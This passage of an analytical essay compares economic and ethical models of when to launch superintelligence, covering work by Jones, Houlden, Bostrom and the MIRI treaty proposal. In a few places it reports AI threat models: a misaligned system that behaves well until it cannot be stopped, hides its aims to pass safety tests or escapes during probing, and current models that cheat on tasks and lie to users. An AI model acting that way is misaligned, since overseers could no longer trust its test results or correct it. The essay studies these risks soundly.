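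Jones also tries giving the far future almost its full weight. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the tolerable risk at a curvature of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because there is more future to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the tolerable risk rises to 91%, because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. He shows that longer lives can justify a large risk even without endless population growth, using an example in which the same number of people are born each year and doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

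These figures differ sharply from the impersonal timing formula's result, which was to launch at a risk below half of one per cent. They differ because Jones's planner must launch now or never, while the formula assumes she can wait.

### If the planner can wait

Jones says in his conclusion that safety work may lower the risk, and that delay may then be better than launching at once. In his case with a curvature of 2, 10% growth and halved mortality, suppose that the risk today is 20% and that each year of safety work cuts it by a tenth. Launching now is worth 366 and never launching is worth 325, so the AI passes Jones's test comfortably. But waiting thirteen years and launching at a risk of about 5% is worth 407. The 29% cutoff is only the risk below which launching is better than never launching, so a Promethean should not use it to choose a launch date.

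One of Houlden's two changes to the running-time model is to let the economy grow by 2% a year when the AI is off, which makes switching it on less attractive. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth when the AI is on and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15. With a utility curvature of 2 and a discount rate of 2%, the planner shouldn't run it at all. Each year of running it carries a 1% chance of losing a future worth 325, an expected loss of 3.25, while the extra eight percentage points of growth are worth only 2.

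Houlden then lets the planner pause to work on safety. He supposes that AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that a six-month pause lowers the risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause helps only when the curvature is low and either the planner discounts the future lightly or the risk falls to 0.9%. At best the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27%, and in other cases it lowers it by around 0.4% because it postpones the growth. A cautious planner also runs the AI for a shorter time, so a pause removes less risk.

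Houlden's original table, for which he let the planner choose the length of the pause, included pauses of five and thirteen years. The thirteen-year pause cut the yearly risk to 0.27%. The table showed no worthwhile pause at higher curvatures, but in August 2025 Houlden reported that his code had settled on local instead of global optima, and that corrected code finds worthwhile pauses the table had missed. The table is therefore poor evidence that a cautious planner should refuse to pause. Houlden also leaves out any gain in lifespan, and he notes that a pause makes AI safer only if people use the time for safety research.

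### How much to spend on safety

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will develop the AI and asks what a selfish population should pay to make it safer. He starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of its GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

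How much people should spend depends on how much risk the money removes. Jones's main case assumes a 1% extinction risk at the end of ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter. The optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade, or about $13,000 per American each year, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If people also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the optimal spending rises to 29.5% of GDP a year.

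This is an enormous sum for a third of a percentage point, and it rests on a guess about how well safety spending works. To account for this uncertainty, Jones runs ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the value of life and the effectiveness of spending. The best amount to spend averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations, but zero in a third of them, because the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it. In the main case, for instance, it falls to zero if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

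The simulations draw the risk evenly from 0% to 2%, which is low by the standards of this debate. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. When he raises the upper limit to 10%, the average recommended spending rises to 20.7% of GDP. I put more weight on the 1% figure, which holds under most of his assumptions, than on any of the larger ones. I doubt safety research could absorb a sixth of the economy, because far too few people know how to do it.

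### Who decides, and what they can learn

Jones's planner acts for everyone, but his model implies that people would disagree about what the planner should do. For someone who consumes half the American average and has the same curvature of 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption, compared with 6 for the average American. If the AI has a yearly extinction risk of 2%, the average American would never switch it on, but the poorer person would run it for more than five years and accept a 10% chance that everyone dies. Using an average hides this conflict, which is awkward because the people with the most to gain from growth have little say over frontier AI.

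Developers make the decisions, but they don't bear all the harm they might cause. Jones thinks the result is almost certainly inefficient without intervention, and he raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

His running-time model also assumes that the yearly risk stays constant and that switching the AI off ends the danger. If most of the risk came in the first year, a planner who survived it would have good reason to keep going, but she should stop sooner if the risk grew as the system became more capable. Growiec and Prettner doubt that she could stop. They expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, and note that extinction could follow much later, when a misaligned system gains some new capability. If they are right, the planner could not count on running the AI for the 4.5 years in the table and then switching it off.

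The planner also knows the risk from the start and never learns more about it. Suppose instead that the yearly risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%, and that the curvature is 2. If she can't find out which risk she faces, she runs the AI for about five years, and the expected score for a year of life rises only from 6 to about 6.1. If she could find out first, she would run it indefinitely in the safe case and never start it in the dangerous one. The expected score would then be 6.5, so most of the possible gain comes from knowing the risk.

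Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, build their model around this kind of learning. A developer decides how far to scale up a technology that may be good or bad, and can't scale it back down. It learns which by scaling up and by waiting. It may know more than the regulator, and it may care less about the harm or keep too much of the gain. A cap on how far the technology may go by each date, revised as evidence comes in, gives the regulator the best protection against the worst case. If the developer chooses to go slower than the cap, society does at least as well, because going slower keeps open the option of stopping. Of the policies that protect best against the worst case, the cap is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. The result still holds when safety research can, given time, turn a bad technology into a good one, provided that this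 is no easier at larger scales.

The theorem doesn't determine how high the speed limit should be, and the regulator has to be able to see how far the developer has gone. If superintelligence is "one-shot", as Growiec and Prettner believe, a speed limit would still give researchers more time, but regulators could not count on learning from small failures when to lower it.

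## Bostrom's 2026 calculation for people alive today

Jones's planner accepts far more risk for longer lives than for greater wealth. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom treats longer life as almost the only benefit of superintelligence. He asks when people alive today should want superintelligence launched, if all that matters is how long and how well they live.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. He thinks this fits better than some critics' comparison to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing daily risk of death. The operation carries a much larger immediate risk, but if she survives, she gains many years in better health. She might sensibly wait for a more skilful surgeon, though not for so long that the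 disease kills her first. In this analogy, the disease stands for ageing and all other causes of death, which together kill about 170,000 people a day.

The comparison to surgery fits an individual better than a species. A patient who dies in surgery is usually survived by her children, but a failed launch of superintelligence would kill them too. A surgeon also asks for the patient's consent before operating, and Haggstrom complains in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom says nothing about consent.

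### Now or never

In the simplest model, we either launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, because world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that with an aligned superintelligence, medicine could stop aging and hold everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk, which includes accidents, is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

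If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when *x* is below about 97%. The break-even risk rises to 98.6% if life after the launch is twice as good as life now. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60, it falls to 33%.

At a 97% risk, the average remaining life is 42 years, but this is an average of two outcomes: a 97% chance that everyone dies at once and a 3% chance that they live for fourteen centuries. The model assumes that nobody can wait for better odds.

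In a footnote, Bostrom adds that *x* can also stand for the expected share of the population that the launch kills. One commenter pointed out that the same arithmetic then favours killing 97% of humanity to give the other 3% their 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous. The commenter argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should find the original gamble even worse, because the surviving 3% could at least have descendants.

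Bostrom replied that the model doesn't show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below that level. He added that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance, and that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology advance. This is a fair defence of what he meant, but in making it he concedes that life expectancy alone cannot determine how much risk to take.

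### When to launch

The second model allows waiting. Let *m*₀ be the yearly hazard of death before the launch, 1/40 or 2.5%, and let *m*₁ be the hazard after a successful one, 1/1,400. As in Binder's model, the catastrophe probability starts at *p*₀ and falls at a continuous rate *r*. If people launch in year *t*, their expected remaining life is

(1 − exp(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + exp(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀ exp(−*rt*)) / *m*₁.

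The first part is the time they live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch goes well, times 1,400 years. The total is highest at

*t** = (1/*r*) × ln(*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)),

or immediately, if that number is negative. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in risk | Best wait | Risk at launch | Chance of dying before launch | Expected remaining life |
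|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 50% | 0% | 700 years |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% | 20% | 774 years |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 9.8% | 17% | 1,059 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% | 4% | 1,330 years |

The 20% row has the same starting risk and rate of progress as the case where the impersonal formula gave a wait of about 21 years. The wait is much shorter here because the annual risk of ordinary death, 2.5%, is twenty-five times the annual extinction risk in that case.

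The risk at launch depends on the two death rates and the rate of progress, but not on the starting risk. Suppose the risk has already fallen to *p*, and people are deciding whether to wait a little longer. Waiting costs them *m*₀ × (1 − *p*) × 1,400 expected years of life for each year they wait, because some of them will die before the launch. It gains them *rp* × 1,400 years from a safer launch, plus the year itself. The two sides are equal when

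*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

As in the impersonal formula, a higher starting risk only lengthens the wait. If the risk starts at 95% and falls by 20% a year, the best wait is 10.2 years instead of 7.3, and people still launch when the risk reaches 9.8%.

If safety work achieves nothing, *r* is zero and the acceptable risk is 97%, as in the first model. Haggstrom notes with alarm that Bostrom's results sometimes favour launching at once with a 95% chance of doom. In this model, they do so only if safety work removes less than about 0.06% of the risk each year.

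Very slow progress favours an early launch because people gain so little by waiting. If the risk falls from 50% to 49.5% in a year, life expectancy after launch rises by 7 years. Over the same year 2.5% of people die, each of whom would have had an expected 700 years after an immediate launch, and this costs the average person 17.5 years. Very fast progress favours an early launch because the danger is soon nearly gone. From a start of 50%, the longest wait is about 9.6 years, and it comes when the risk falls by 7% or 8% a year. (Bostrom's own table has an error for a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year: it gives a wait of 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.)

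This result is uncomfortable for a Promethean, because under the formula poor progress in safety research is a reason to stop waiting for it, even at a risk of 50%. With the same 1% progress and a background hazard of 0.1%, humanity should wait about 170 years under the impersonal formula and launch at a risk of 9%. Binder wrote in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that he was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Under Bostrom's formula, launching is often justified at several times that risk.

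One commenter suspected that the model would postpone the launch forever, because if the average person always has 40 years left, anyone who repeats the calculation next year will get the same recommended wait. But the risk will have fallen by then, so the remaining wait will be a year shorter.

### How much superintelligence would have to deliver

Several commenters called the 1,400 years arbitrary, but a larger figure would barely change the results. Even if success meant living for ever, the acceptable risk in the 20% row would rise only from 9.8% to 10.1%, and the wait would shorten by less than two months. As in the impersonal formula, the size of a very large prize nearly cancels out. One commenter was therefore wrong to think that choosing a million years would have made an immediate launch optimal in the model in all but extreme cases.

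If superintelligence adds only 20 years of life, the best wait in the 20% row grows from 7.3 years to 12. With safety progress of 5% a year, it grows from 8.8 years to 30. With progress of 1% a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 74 years.

Another commenter doubted that everyone would get the longer life. Suppose one person in ten lives for 1,400 years after a successful launch and the other nine gain nothing. The average is then 176 years, and the best wait based on that average is 8.3 years, only one year more than before. But no one in this example gets the average, and nine people in ten would risk death for no benefit. That risk would still be acceptable under a calculation that adds up life-years.

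The model also has mortality fall on the day of the launch. Bostrom says that medical breakthroughs from AI systems just short of general intelligence would need long clinical trials and more time to reach most of the world. Medicines designed by a superintelligence might too. A ten-year lag would take about 300 years off the prize but leave the best wait at 7.3 years, because the same lag would follow a launch at any date.

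The more serious doubt is whether superintelligence is the only way to get longer lives. Commenters asked why Bostrom had not estimated the chance that ordinary biotechnology, narrower AI tools or people with enhanced intelligence would slow ageing within a few decades. He discusses the possibility as a variation on the main case but doesn't say how likely it is. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because no more people would die in that time than now die in ten years. Even if medicine only halved the death rate, the wait would grow from 7.3 years to 10.3 with safety progress of 20% a year, and from 8.8 years to 19 with progress of 5%.

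Brain preservation would have a similar effect, if a later superintelligence could revive the people preserved. Someone who gives this an even chance of working should treat each death before the launch as roughly half a death. Bostrom agreed in the discussion that progress in preservation or in longevity medicine would lengthen the best wait. He thought current preservation methods had at least a decent chance of being good enough, but hardly anyone uses them, and he saw formidable social obstacles.

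Some critics objected that the model treats death as the worst outcome. They feared a world in which a few powerful people control an obedient superintelligence and everyone else lives in permanent servitude. The formula can include such outcomes. If a failed launch is on average as bad as a successful one is good, the acceptable risk halves. In the 20% row it falls to 4.9%, and the wait grows by about three years. Bostrom, however, says that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the tolerable chance of misalignment could be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction, but this follows only if the survivors would be glad to be alive.

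### Impatience, better lives and fear of death

Bostrom then adds three refinements, each on top of the last. With a starting risk of 50%, the best waits are:

| Yearly fall in risk | Basic model | Discounting at 3% a year | Life also twice as good | Risk aversion as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 29.1 years | none | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
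| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

At a modest discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 years of life expectancy count as only about 33 years, and 40 years count as 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the ordinary one, instead of 35 times as much. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the break-even risk drops from 97%, the most startling number in the paper, to 44%. Discounting also changes the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years when safety progress is slow, but it makes little difference when progress is fast.

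If life after a successful launch is also better, people lose more by delaying it. But with discounting at 3% and risk falling by 20% a year, even an infinitely good life would justify launching only at a risk of about 20% or less, because waiting still improves a person's chance of reaching that life.

A large enough improvement in life also reverses the effect of discounting. If life after the launch is ten times as good and risk falls by 20% a year, adding the 3% discount rate shortens the best wait from 7.2 years to 4.4, because an impatient person dislikes postponing such a large improvement.

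Bostrom models risk aversion with a curvature parameter of 0.26, so a life's value is its total good years raised to the power 0.74. Doubling the good years makes a life about 1.67 times as valuable. He takes the figure from health economics, where estimates of the power usually fall between 0.65 and 0.85. He also tries a different form of utility function and gets broadly similar waits, though this form can imply much more caution when the potential gain is very large.

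The parameter implies only mild caution. Without discounting, a curvature of 0.26 means that a woman with 40 years left should accept a coin toss that gives her 102 years to live on heads and kills her at once on tails. Many people would surely refuse. The estimates presumably come from questions about ordinary lengths of life, so they are weak evidence about how anyone values a second millennium. Bostrom's utility function has no ceiling, unlike the one Jones prefers, although Jones's applies to consumption rather than years of life.

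A person might think that 1,400 years of life would be worth only twice as much to her as 40. In the first model, she breaks even at a risk of 50%. If she can wait and the risk falls by 20% a year, she should launch after about ten years, when the risk reaches 5%. The diminishing value of extra years therefore matters less when she can wait, though it still halves the risk she should accept.

### The old, the young and the worst off

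The calculation uses an average of 40 remaining years, but the interests of older and younger people conflict. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 20% a year, someone with 10 years left should want a launch after 2.2 years, when the risk has fallen to 31%. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait nine years, until the risk is 6.7%. Other things being equal, poor or miserable people should also prefer an earlier date, much as poorer people accept more risk in Jones's model.

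Many theories of social policy give extra weight to whoever is worst off. Bostrom argues that this favors a shorter wait, because old, sick and poor people tend to benefit from haste. He thinks people in poor countries can expect to die sooner on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

Bostrom's argument depends on how one decides who is badly off. He argues that young people don't have a stronger claim just because they have lived less so far. He imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without treatment, and a single dose that would let one of them live to 50. The child's claim to the dose doesn't seem stronger.

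Bostrom also considers, and rejects, the idea that about seventy years fill a life and further years add little. If that were true, the old would have almost nothing to gain from a launch and the young could lose most of a normal lifespan, so the best wait would be much longer. He suspects that people associate extra years with pain and loneliness, which a good superintelligence could remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, which suggests that even people in poor health put a high value on staying alive.

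But his case for haste compares people by how well off they would be without superintelligence. If the launch fails, the worst-off people will be the children who die at five or ten. Someone who gives priority to the worst outcomes, and not only to people with the worst prospects, could reasonably want a slower launch than the ordinary calculation recommends.

### What the calculation leaves out

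Haggstrom mainly objects that Bostrom, a founder of longtermism, has published a case for speed that gives future generations no weight. In the forum version, Bostrom says the impersonal analysis he has put off "might never get done". Haggstrom thinks restricting the paper to existing people lets Bostrom disown any reckless conclusion as a mere calculation, and says Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish first.

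In the discussion, Bostrom said he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or claim to endorse it all things considered. He said it might be one part of a more complicated view, with a vote in a sort of moral parliament. Working out what a theory implies is standard practice in philosophy, and he had done the same for the impersonal view in 2003. He also argued that governments act more as if they serve their current citizens than as if they care equally about everyone who might ever live. They spend much more on current services than on preventing climate change, and they leave later generations with large debts.

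A critic answered that people can give future generations less weight without being indifferent to human extinction. Governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years, which would be odd if they cared only about people alive now. Others replied that falling birth rates and weak climate policies show how little most people care about posterity. The evidence doesn't settle how much people care, but even fairly weak concern changes the date.

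One commenter proposed a rough test of this, which supposes that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the 20% row, their life expectancy would fall from 1,059 years to 953. They could then wait about 15 years instead of 7.3, and the risk at launch would fall from 9.8% to 1.7%. With safety progress of 5%, the same sacrifice lengthens the wait from 8.8 years to nearly 22 and halves the risk, from 32% to 16%. Life expectancy falls slowly as the wait extends past its best point, so existing people can make their descendants much safer by giving up a small share of their own expected years. This seems the most useful result of the debate, and a stronger objection to launching early than the claim that Bostrom chose the wrong ethical theory.

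The calculation also measures how well people's lives go rather than whether they get what they want. Haggstrom imagines asking an average person what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in order to live to 1,000. He expects the person to respond with disbelief rather than answer 95%, or even 1%. He offers no survey, but he is probably right that few people would accept Bostrom's figures. Commenters added that people want the world to continue and want to live in a world they can understand. Many religious or conservative people find biological immortality repellent, so for them it may count as a harm.

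Bostrom does consider love for other people. An old woman may prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but they may prefer an earlier one for hers, so he expects the effects to roughly cancel. That can only be true of relatives who are already alive, because if a woman only hopes for grandchildren, they don't yet exist to have a preference that could offset her wish for a safer launch.

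### Why a late pause is worth more

All the waits so far assume that safety improves at a steady rate, which Bostrom doubts. Until artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human abilities across the board, exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and hope that their methods carry over. Once they have AGI, they can look for failures while slowly raising its capabilities, build in ways to oversee it, and use its help in the research. He expects a burst of progress, which he calls a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns as researchers use up the easier ideas.

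He therefore divides the time before launch into two phases, one before AGI is ready to deploy and one after. The risk falls by 5% or 10% a year in the first phase. In the second, it falls at a yearly rate of 70% for some weeks or months, then 25% for about a year, then 5% or 10% for several more years, and finally 2%.

In the basic life-expectancy model, suppose the risk is 50% when AGI first exists, falls to 33% during the fastest period of progress, which lasts four months, and reaches 25% after another year. If progress then slows to 5% a year, the acceptable risk is 32%, so people should launch then, after a pause of sixteen months. That pause halves the risk, which would have taken more than thirteen years at the slower rate. If progress slows only to 10% a year, the acceptable risk is 19%, and the pause should last just over four years. In Bostrom's own version, which includes discounting,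 better lives and risk aversion, the best pause is also often between a few months and a few years.

Even a short lead over competitors could therefore be valuable. A developer four months ahead could pause during the period of fastest safety progress, and would reduce the risk as much as nearly eight years of progress at 5% a year. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up. But he also says that it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is only a few months.

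He gives another reason to keep the pause short. Systems close to AGI might help people make biological weapons or set off a major war, so the yearly chance of dying could rise just as the pause begins. Doubling the death rate modestly shortens his recommended pauses.

The windfall is a plausible guess, and nobody can check it before the system exists. If it never came and the risk kept falling by only 5% a year, a developer that launched after sixteen months as planned would face a 47% risk. The model also assumes that a system cannot cause a catastrophe until someone launches it. That may be wrong, because in Gan's laboratory systems in use are already a hazard during safety research. If an AGI could escape while researchers were probing it, the most productive period for safety research would also be a dangerous one.

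### Launching on evidence

Bostrom's last model adds safety tests, which give a developer a way to find out whether the windfall has arrived. When AGI first exists, its probability of causing catastrophe is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the system's risk by another fifth. The chance that a system fails a test equals its chance of causing catastrophe, so a system with a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails 30% of the time.

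By the time of the first test, safety work has lowered the average risk to 40%. The estimate falls to about 24% if the system passes and rises to about 64% if it fails. One test can thus change a decision, but it cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, because systems at either level usually pass. Bostrom describes the tests as better at separating "clearly terrible" from "not obviously terrible".

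With tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Under this rule, the launch usually comes within a year or two, unless the system began with a high risk. The rule is better than any fixed date, but the measured benefit is small, partly because Bostrom assumes that the tests are infrequent and weak. He also warns that testing is useful only if the people in charge are willing to delay when a system fails.

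The model also relies on the assumption that dangerous systems fail tests more often than safe ones. Haggstrom argues that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its aims or abilities. If a dangerous system could recognise and pass every test, the estimate after a pass would stay at 40%. A developer who trusted the tests would instead lower it to 24%, gain unjustified confidence with each further pass, and launch after several.

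### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to slow down before they scale it up and deploy it widely. One commenter compared this to speeding towards a cliff edge and pulling the handbrake at the last moment.

The claim that late safety work is more productive is only part of the case for speed in the first phase. Suppose that AGI is five years away, the risk today is 50%, and safety work lowers it by 5% a year until then. With the sixteen-month pause described above, people would launch in a little over six years at a risk of 19%. If they had AGI today and took the same pause, they would launch at a risk of 25%. By Bostrom's reasoning, the earlier launch is still better, because life expectancy would be 1,016 years instead of 969. The extra extinction risk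 reduces the average person's life expectancy by less than five more years of ordinary deaths would.

Bostrom cautions that technical difficulty and competition largely determine when AGI arrives, and that small changes in the later pause probably matter more than small changes in the arrival date. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could do harm. He opens the forum version by reminding readers that other important factors affect which timeline would be best overall.

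His critics doubt that these cautions will spread as widely as the slogan. One predicted that people would quote the paper as general support for acceleration and retreat to its narrow assumptions whenever anyone challenged them. Haggstrom writes that the thought of policymakers reading it gives him nightmares, and he worries that it will encourage Amodei to press ahead. Another critic objected that the conclusion makes the surgery comparison without the condition that only existing people's welfare counts. Bostrom pointed out that the title mentions "Existing People", but that is a weak answer because existing people care about what happens after they die.

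The two halves of the slogan also need different assumptions. If the late windfall is real, both the person-affecting view and the impersonal view favour pausing once AGI exists, and the impersonal view favours a much longer pause. In the example, however, the impersonal view counts against hurrying to reach AGI, because five more years of safety work beforehand would lower the extinction risk by nearly six percentage points, while a background hazard of 0.1% a year would add only about half a point. A Promethean who gives future generations substantial weight should therefore accept the slogan's advice to pause once AGI exists, but not its advice to get there quickly.

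## Two proposals to halt now and build later

Bostrom would have developers pause after reaching AGI, but two proposals from 2025 would stop them earlier and leave superintelligence for later. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on alignment for two decades, want an international treaty. They argue for it in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has a long online supplement. The other proposal is the one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence from the Future of Life Institute, whose leader, Tegmark, used it to distinguish his two camps. Both proposals include only a vague condition for ending the halt.

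### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect present methods to fail

Neither author objects to superintelligence itself. In the supplement's *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky writes that it would be "a great tragedy" if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. He was an accelerationist for several years, until he concluded that greater intelligence wouldn't by itself produce alignment.

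They object to how developers now make AI. As MIRI's *The Problem* explains, engineers write a learning algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until its answers score well. Nobody chooses what each number does, and nobody can yet read the system's goals from them. Because the scores depend only on behaviour, training can't distinguish a system that aims to help people from one that aims at high ratings if both give the same answers. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which worked well until people invented junk food.

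A wrong goal matters more as a system gets better at long-term planning. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and harder to achieve once someone has switched the system off or retrained it. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it. MIRI compares tests on weaker systems to checking whether a candidate would abuse high office by giving him some power in a board game while he knows he is being watched. Developers normally learn from failures, but here the first serious failure could kill everyone. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments don't intervene.

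Each step is plausible, but a figure above 90% requires all of them to hold in almost every case. The comparison with evolution is loose because developers can partly inspect a system's motives and correct its faults, which has no equivalent in natural selection. MIRI replies that developers understand little of what they see inside a system, and that penalising dangerous thoughts may only teach it to hide them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that current models cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. This is good evidence that training leaves faults behind, but weaker evidence that the faults will grow as systems improve or that nobody will find the dangerous ones in time.

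Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, so their case for a halt doesn't require a risk as high as 90%. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. How long a halt such a risk would justify depends on whose losses count. If safety work cuts the risk by 20% a year and the background hazard is 0.1% a year, the impersonal formula gives a wait of about 14 years for a starting risk of 10% and 24 years for 90%. Bostrom's formula for people alive today gives about five weeks for a starting risk of 10%, so anyone who accepts it would see little need for a treaty unless the risk were higher.

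### The treaty

The book's supplement includes *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody could safely test a system for this ability, the draft presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This partly answers the OpenAI employee who refused to sign Tegmark's statement because nobody agrees on what "superintelligence" means.

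MIRI's governance team published a fuller version in November 2025. Under its terms, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets them out, nobody could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and any run above 10²² would need approval. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. People could keep using models like it, but nobody could train another that large. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. (Sanctions and, as a last resort, military force would back these rules.)

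The agreement also restricts research, which its drafters concede is "normally a bad idea". They include the restriction because better algorithms reduce the computing power a given model needs by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for ten years, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 2 × 10¹⁹. Limiting only large training runs might therefore work for a few years but not for decades. The agreement still allows narrow systems, such as those for self-driving cars and medical diagnosis.

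Bostrom expects the most productive safety research to come once AGI exists, but this agreement would stop developers before they built an AGI that could automate AI research. Scher and colleagues would stop this early because nobody can predict how large a training run must be before the result is dangerous, and because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who might train another. They admit that monitoring chips and researchers creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they think the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

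### Is "now or never" a false choice?

Yudkowsky argues that rushing to build superintelligence would kill the dying people it is meant to save. He calls "now or never" a false dichotomy, since humanity can build superintelligence later, after doing the work properly. He says the sick have better options in the meantime. Gene therapy and cancer vaccines are promising, narrow AI could speed up medical research, and people can have their brains preserved.

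Yudkowsky is right that delay is not refusal, and Bostrom's own timing model allows for waiting. But for someone who will die within a few years, the choice is now or never unless one of those other options works. If a launch today had a 90% chance of killing everyone, she should prefer the other options if they offered her more than a 10% chance of a much longer life. If the risk were 20%, they would have to offer more than 80%, which is hard to believe of any of them. So his claim that the dying would do better under a halt depends on his very high estimate of the risk.

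### Making humans smarter

Yudkowsky and Soares think that alignment is solvable in principle but beyond today's researchers. They would most like to use a halt to make some people more intelligent. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, another page of the supplement, compares alignment researchers to alchemists, who often felt sure they were about to make gold. Yudkowsky and Soares worry that people who think they have solved alignment will be equally mistaken. They hope that people a step or two beyond Einstein or John von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves, and that a team of them, given years or decades, might succeed on the first attempt. Enhanced researchers would also have ordinary human motives, which nobody can assume of an AI.

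The authors call the plan "very uncertain", don't claim expertise in the biology, and say that people who dislike the plan can still support a halt. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, the supplement's page for potential collaborators, lists work on selecting embryos, editing genes in embryos or adults, and connecting brains to computers. The list includes Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, in which he warns that he made up all the numbers in his summary table.

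Suppose parents using embryo selection create ten embryos and choose the one with the highest genetic score for intelligence. If the score captures 10% of the variation between people, standard genetic theory predicts an average gain of roughly 5 IQ points. If it captures half, the gain is about 11.5 points. If a whole generation gained 5 points, about four times as many people would have an IQ above 160, assuming scores follow the usual bell curve. That would produce many more outstanding scientists, but probably none more capable than Einstein.

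Larger gains would need methods not yet proven in people. One is iterated embryo selection, in which a laboratory would grow eggs and sperm from the cells of a selected embryo, combine them into new embryos and select again, repeating this several times before any child is born. A commenter on the overview suggested that enhancement could lead to more enhancement, because raising average IQ by 30 points would put many more clever people to work on further gains. Someone replied that there were some easy improvements, such as removing lead from the environment, but that most take a generation, which is slow when the danger is AI.

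Even if the biology works, the halt might have to last half a century: perhaps ten years for researchers to develop a method, twenty-five for the children to grow up and learn the field, and fifteen for them to work on alignment. Enhancing adults would save most of the twenty-five years, but so far there are only a few speculative proposals for doing it.

Whether the fifty-year enhancement plan is worthwhile depends on how quickly ordinary safety research would reduce the risk in the meantime. If the plan cut the risk from 50% to 5%, with a background hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of a good outcome would be about 90%. Ordinary research that removed 20% of the remaining risk each year would raise that chance to 97.5% in 21 years. If it removed only 2% a year, the best choice without enhancement would be to wait 117 years, for about an 85% chance, so enhancement would be both faster and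 safer. The plan therefore protects against slow progress in ordinary research, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect. But it would be a large sacrifice for people alive today. On Bostrom's life-expectancy measure, the plan is better than an immediate launch only if that launch carries a risk above about 71%.

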